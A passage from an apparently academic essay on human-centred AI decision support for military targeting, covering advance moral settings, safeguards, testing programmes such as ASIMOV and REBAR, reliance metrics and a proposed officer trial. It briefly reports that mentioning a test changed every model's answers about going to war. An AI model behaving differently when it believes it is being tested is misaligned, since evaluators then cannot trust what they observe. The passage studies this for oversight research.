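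The safeguards also in effect favour waiting. A commander who wants to strike at once must wait until minute 7 for the superior's answer, and by then there is a 22% chance that the launcher has left. People who think killing is worse than failing to save will welcome this, but the designers have made this moral choice for everyone who uses the system.

Ordering the drone first has its own drawbacks. Another unit may need the drone, and the launcher's crew may hear it and drive off. A headquarters with ten alerts and two drones could not follow the rule.

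### Settling values before a crisis

Much of this work could happen months earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish *prior control*, in which people instruct a system before a moral problem arises, from *real-time control*, in which they instruct it when the problem arises. For example, a person decides before a surveillance mission that a drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone then follows that rule. Prior control gives people more time to deliberate but less information about the situation than real-time control does. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while keeping the ability to adjust them at the last minute.

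A government could use the quiet period to settle several matters for cases like the launcher:

- the range of moral weights it regards as acceptable
- the casualty limit and who may lift it
- the past decisions that officers will study as exemplars
- a standing permission to send a drone whenever a target is near homes.

If it settled on a moral weight between 1 and 2, for example, the launcher calculation would favour the drone pass at any weight in that range. The commander would not have to work out a moral weight in the ninety seconds available for comparing options. A superior could also approve certain strikes in advance, on stated conditions, which would avoid the two-minute call. Lawyers, allies and civilian experts could take part in these discussions, which they could not do at minute 3.

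Early decisions also protect against choices made in anger during wartime, as Robinson intended for his assistant, but only if leaders cannot quietly change them later. A rule could require that two authorities agree to any change and that the audit trail record it.

People who set moral values in advance don't know the details of the case in which the software will apply them. A group that sets a limit of 5 deaths probably imagines a typical building on a typical night. It does not know that families from three other streets have taken shelter in this one, or that a ceasefire begins at dawn. A designer can reduce this problem by storing each value with the assumptions behind it. If the group assumed that a building holds its usual residents, and a new report contradicted this, the software could flag that the value no longer applies and return the question to the commander. It could not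 do this for assumptions that nobody wrote down. This approach extends the idea of an operational domain, meaning the conditions a machine is designed to work in, to the moral decisions people have given it.

The other loss concerns responsibility. A commander may feel that the officials who set the casualty limit have already made the hard choice, while those officials are far away and may never learn how it turned out. The nurses felt less responsible for delayed consequences, which suggests that officials may also feel very little responsibility for a strike that happens months after they set the limit.

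For these reasons, some questions should be left until the crisis. A group can decide beforehand who may lift the limit, but not whether a drone pass will be feasible on a given night or whether the harm will be excessive in relation to a given target. Pre-approved strikes deserve particular suspicion because they save the most time, and they save it by removing the person who was supposed to assess the case afresh.

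### An adversary that decides faster

The most common objection to all these steps is that an enemy that skips them will act first. In the launcher case, suppose the enemy's software tells crews to move twice as often. The chance that the launcher leaves during the drone pass then rises from 25% to 44%, and an immediate strike gives the lowest weighted total for any moral weight below about 1.27, rather than only below 1. A faster enemy therefore makes waiting harder to justify for some commanders, though not for those who give much more weight to the deaths they cause.

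*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* adds a moral version of the objection. Leaders who hold back to keep their hands clean may accept harm to others that they could have foreseen and avoided. The extra half a death expected in the city is a small example. Defenders of safeguards should admit such harm.

However, speed matters more at some levels of decision than others, and the objection is serious mainly when a force has minutes to act. A warship under missile attack has seconds, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept that tools for reflection cannot work there. Controls set in advance can, as Goalkeeper's restriction to open water illustrates. A government deciding whether to go to war usually has hours or days, so spending seven minutes on safeguards would do no significant harm.

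Deciding quickly is useful only if the decision is right. An enemy that strikes decoys wastes its weapons, and one that attacks on a false warning may start a war it did not want. If both sides cut back on checks to keep up with each other, both become more likely to act on an error, and neither gains a lasting lead.

Humanitarian law does not change because an enemy ignores it, though the duty to take *feasible* precautions already allows for urgency. Davison asked the panel whether the need for human judgement means that the law sets a speed limit. Nobody has established a limit measured in minutes. But a force that chooses a tempo too fast for its officers to verify targets can hardly cite that tempo as a reason why verification was not feasible.

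### Safeguards as routine clicks

People who see the same form many times a day tend to stop reading it. The commander may learn that entering "military necessity" is enough to fill the reason box, and the superior may approve every request. In one respect this would be worse than having no safeguards, because the audit trail would make careless decisions look careful.

Jovchevski and colleagues concede that the worry is well founded and that checklists have the same weakness. They propose designing the system to counter it. A reflection machine could ask follow-up questions that users cannot predict, and respond to what someone wrote instead of only checking that the box is filled in. If the commander wrote that the launcher "looks real", the next question might be what a good decoy would look like. A language model could do this much better than a fixed form.

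A model that asks the questions also influences the answer. Jovchevski and colleagues think this risk is lower than with ordinary advice, because questions are not presented as correct answers. That is plausible, but questions can steer people too, particularly if the model always challenges a decision to wait and never a decision to strike. Jovchevski and colleagues also warn that over months of use, the person and the model may adapt to each other until their exchanges become comfortable and shallow.

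Applying the safeguards to fewer decisions may help more than making them more sophisticated. In a study by van Diggelen and colleagues, eight soldiers tried a search and rescue mission with robots in virtual reality, and some said that human control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions. With 5,000 targets a day, 20 reviewers would have under six minutes for each, so they could not use the seven-minute launcher procedure for every target. A force could reserve that procedure for targets that are near civilians, above a casualty limit or doubtfully identified, and give the rest a shorter check.

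Such a rule gives analysts an incentive to keep cases out of the strict category. If they know that an estimate of 6 deaths triggers the long procedure and 5 does not, more estimates may come out at exactly 5. The audit trail could reveal such a cluster, which would show the force that its staff were treating the safeguard as an obstacle. The force could then add reviewers or accept fewer targets, though either would reduce the speed that armed forces buy the software for.

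## How to test whether such a system works

The safeguards slow a headquarters down, so an armed force needs to know whether they improve its decisions enough to justify the delay. Engineers usually test software by comparing its answers with the right ones. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that nobody can test ethics this way, because a benchmark needs well-defined tasks and ethical tasks are rarely well defined. Experts cannot agree on how many civilian deaths a target justifies, so they could not write an answer key for the launcher case.

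### Success without an answer key

Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring models against a value a person had chosen beforehand, but this method tests only whether software follows instructions. There are better signs of success that most people on every side of the dispute could accept.

A good system should lead to fewer clear violations, meaning decisions that are wrong on any reasonable view, such as firing beside the apartment block after the drone has reported a decoy. Testers can count these, as Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets, and should report them separately from contested decisions. A single average could make a model look reliable only because most of the cases were easy. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on real moral dilemmas and found that the models matched human judgements where people mostly agreed, but drew on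 a narrower range of values than people did where people disagreed.

The system should also lead to better-reasoned human decisions. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score a language model's reasoning instead of its verdict. They check whether it identifies the morally relevant facts, weighs them, gives moral reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when information is missing. A panel could score officers' written reasons the same way. Two officers who disagreed about striking the launcher could both score well if each had noticed that nobody had counted the people in the block.

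However, a model can give fluent reasons by imitating moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses this problem, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) offers a partial check by changing details that should not matter morally and seeing whether the model still picks out the same considerations. For example, a tester could rename the street or describe the city before the apartment block. Testers would not need to agree on the right answer, but the check would not catch a model that was consistently wrong.

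Officers should rely on the software more when it is more reliable. Testers can measure this only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a launcher is genuine.

### ASIMOV and tests of the software alone

The most ambitious public attempt to measure the ethical performance of military AI is a DARPA programme called ASIMOV. In *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA invited researchers to build tests for autonomous weapons, which the agency regards as the hardest case. The tests would measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how well a weapon performs in it.

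DARPA set three measures for the tests themselves:

- *Coverage* is the share of situations that a test can score at all. If it can score 800 out of 1,000, coverage is 80%. The goal was 80% in the first year and 95% in the second.
- *Repeatability* is how often slightly different versions of a situation get the same score. If 30 out of 50 do, it is 60%. The goals were 68% and then 95%.
- *Compactness* is how far researchers can cut the number of inputs while keeping 90% of the coverage. Going from 100 inputs to 40 gives 2.5.

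A test could do well on all three and still measure the wrong thing, since a faulty scoring rule can give the same answer every time. DARPA also suggests researchers may one day count ethical true and false positives, much as they count correct and incorrect detections. An ethical false positive would presumably be an attack the weapon approved but should have refused, so this count would work best for clear violations.

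In December 2024, DARPA announced that it had awarded seven contracts for its ASIMOV programme, including ones to Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The programme's page (DARPA, *ASIMOV*) lists aims but no results.

In May 2026, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a DARPA-funded test that uses ASIMOV's vocabulary. The team broke five Pentagon principles for AI, such as "responsible" and "traceable", into 135 things that a simulation can record. They then ran a simulated drone through 215 versions of a mission to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar. The drone identified objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions,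 which a test of mission success alone would have missed. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

The scores need careful reading because failing an easy check can raise them. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and a run's score is the difficulty of the easiest check the drone passed. In the team's example, a drone that passes checks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easiest check but passes the other two, it scores 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100% to 67%, so the failure remains visible. But a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the drone that failed a check to the one that passed all three.

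Diller and colleagues' example of "ethical difficulty" depends on rain, fog, altitude and the time of day, which make a vehicle harder to see. The launcher case would be just as hard morally in good visibility.

### Why good software may not improve decisions

ASIMOV and REBAR concern machines that act by themselves. When software only advises, Probasco and colleagues recommend treating the person and the machine as a single system and considering the capabilities and limits of both. Software that is right 95% of the time doesn't help officers who ignore it, and if they always obey it, they will act on its mistakes too.

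*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 Australian experiment that illustrates the first problem. In it, 81 officer cadets acted as gunners protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

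Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference. In one set of clips, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle, so they tended to shoot people they should have spared. Correct labels did not detectably reduce this error. Testing the labelling software alone would have shown that one version was more accurate, but not that cadets did about equally well with both.

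Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. The cadets could also see the stranger, whereas a commander often cannot see the target. In the drone experiment with random advice, people deferred to the advice far too much. Since users can rely on a system too little or too much, testers have to observe the people who will use that particular system.

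### The metrics that Johnson proposes

Johnson proposes three metrics for the interaction between people and AI: transparency, override frequency and the psychological effects on decision-makers.

To measure *transparency*, it would be more useful to test what officers understood than to count the explanations the software offers, since the ambulance nurses in the pandemic simulation made little use of explanations while deciding. After a decision, a tester could hide the screen and ask officers how old the image was, what nobody had checked, and whether the recommendation would have changed if the launcher had stood in an open field.

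*Override frequency* is the share of recommendations that people reject. A very low figure might suggest automation bias, but reviewers with the same figure can differ greatly in how well they catch errors. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects only those 50 has an override frequency of 5%, and so does a reviewer who accepts all 50 and rejects 50 correct ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
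| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80% of 50 = 40 | 20% of 50 = 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 3% of 950 = 28.5 | 6.2% of 950 = 58.9 |
| All overrides | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Override frequency | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 40 |

Reviewer B lets through four times as many mistakes. Rejecting 6.9% of recommendations at random would catch between three and four of the wrong ones, so the ten that B caught is not much better than chance.

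Override frequency also changes with the software. If an update cuts the wrong recommendations from 50 to 10 in 1,000, Reviewer A's falls from 6.9% to 3.8% (8 + 29.7 = 37.7), although A is as careful as before. A force that set a target for overrides would make matters worse, because officers could meet it by rejecting a few unimportant recommendations.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from a general readiness to reject advice. The ability is called *d′*:

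*d′* = *z*(share of wrong advice rejected) − *z*(share of right advice rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Reviewer A scores 0.84 − (−1.88) = 2.72 and Reviewer B scores −0.84 − (−1.54) = 0.70, while guessing scores 0. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this theory to compare kinds of AI support. It found that systems that recommend an answer can change how much evidence people require before they decide, even if their overall performance stays similar. Systems that help people examine hypotheses left that threshold about the same as without AI. This modestly supports showing options side by side.

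Researchers also study what people do when the advice conflicts with their first answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting how often people switch to the AI's answer does not show whether they should have switched. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measure both how often people keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong and how often they abandon a wrong first answer when the advice is right. An officer who keeps 15 of 20 correct answers and abandons 16 of 20 wrong ones scores 75% and 80%.

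The human-centred system would make these rates easy to calculate, because the commander records a first judgement before seeing the comparison. But the rates leave out cases where the officer and the software make the same mistake, which may be the most dangerous cases if both draw on the same outdated database.

*Psychological effects* could include tiredness, confidence and how responsible officers feel. Most studies ask people how much they trust the software, which is a poor substitute for watching what they do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and argues that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Attempts to improve reliance had positive effects in seven of the studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so the results may not apply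 to experienced officers.

### What 300 clean trials prove

All these metrics concern mistakes that happen often enough to count. Suppose a system goes through 300 independent trials without recommending a single clearly unlawful strike. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the trials fail to rule out at 95% confidence:

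*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Dividing 3 by the number of trials completed without a failure gives a rough upper limit on a system's failure rate. After 300 such trials, the system could still fail about once in 100 uses, which would mean 50 unlawful recommendations a day if it made 5,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial took a commander 12 minutes, the exercises would run day and night for 250 days.

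Simulations can produce thousands of trials quickly, but the formula requires the trials to be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 situations with ten near-identical versions of each, and those versions tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to what 30 trials would provide. The limit then rises from 1% to about 10%.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings from overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. A new version of the software may also behave differently, so trials of the old version are weaker evidence of how the new one will perform.

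Testers can stage the situations most likely to cause a disaster, such as a hospital that has moved, two databases with conflicting records or an enemy that fakes a launch. This finds faults that random trials would miss, but it cannot show how often those faults will occur in war. To prevent the worst outcomes, a military therefore has to rely partly on limits that hold even when the software is wrong.

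### A trial with officers

Supporters and critics of human-centred software disagree partly about what officers will do, so an experiment could inform the debate. Researchers could randomly assign experienced officers to three groups. The first would decide without decision-support software, using maps and intelligence reports. The second would use ordinary decision-support software, with a ranked list and a recommended strike. The third would use the human-centred version.

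Each officer would make decisions in eight crises, four with a deadline of 12 minutes and four with an hour, which would fit into a day. Every crisis would have a probable target, doubt about what it is, civilians nearby and a way to check, but the details would differ. One might involve a launcher beside an apartment block, and another a boat in a fishing harbour. The researchers would rotate the crises so that every group faced each one equally often under both deadlines.

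In each set of four, the software would be wrong once, either by classifying a decoy as genuine or by omitting a crowd. A 25% error rate is probably higher than a force would accept, but at a more realistic 5%, an officer would have to decide 20 crises to meet one mistake on average. The researchers would not reveal any outcomes until the end, because officers who discovered the first mistake would start looking for others.

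The officers should not know that the trial concerns bad advice. The researchers could tell them that it compares ways of running a headquarters, give them the same warnings about the software that real users get, and explain the deception afterwards. An ethics committee would have to approve this. The software's instructions should not mention a test either. In an earlier experiment, one sentence about a test changed all 20 models' answers about going to war.

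Lawyers and officers from several countries would agree beforehand on which decisions counted as clear violations. They would also score each participating officer's reasons without knowing which group that officer was in.

| Result | What it would show |
| --- | --- |
| The human-centred group rejects more wrong advice than the ordinary group and accepts as much right advice | The safeguards improve judgement, as Johnson hopes |
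| It rejects more of both | The safeguards make officers warier, but not necessarily better at spotting mistakes |
| It does better only with an hour to decide | The safeguards suit governments and planners better than the launcher's commander |
| Both groups with software commit more violations than officers alone | The advice does harm that the safeguards do not undo |
| Its reasons score higher, but its violations do not fall | The safeguards improve explanations more than decisions |
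| All three groups decide alike | Officers ignore the software, or the crises were too easy |

The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose officers with ordinary support reject half of the wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% under one deadline, the researchers would need about 93 officers in each group, or 279 in all. That is more than three times the number of participants in the Australian experiment, and experienced officers are harder to recruit than cadets. Even a trial of this size would be too small to provide evidence about disasters that happen once in 10,000 decisions.

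The researchers could also score the software's own recommendations on the same crises, without the planted mistakes. This would provide the comparison with experienced people that Omand's case lacks. If the software committed fewer clear violations than any group of officers, that would strengthen the claim that machines can protect civilians better in crises of this kind, but it would not affect Sparrow's objection.

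One day of decisions cannot reveal moral deskilling. To test for it, the researchers would have to let two of the groups keep using their software for a year, then give all three groups a new set of crises with every system switched off.
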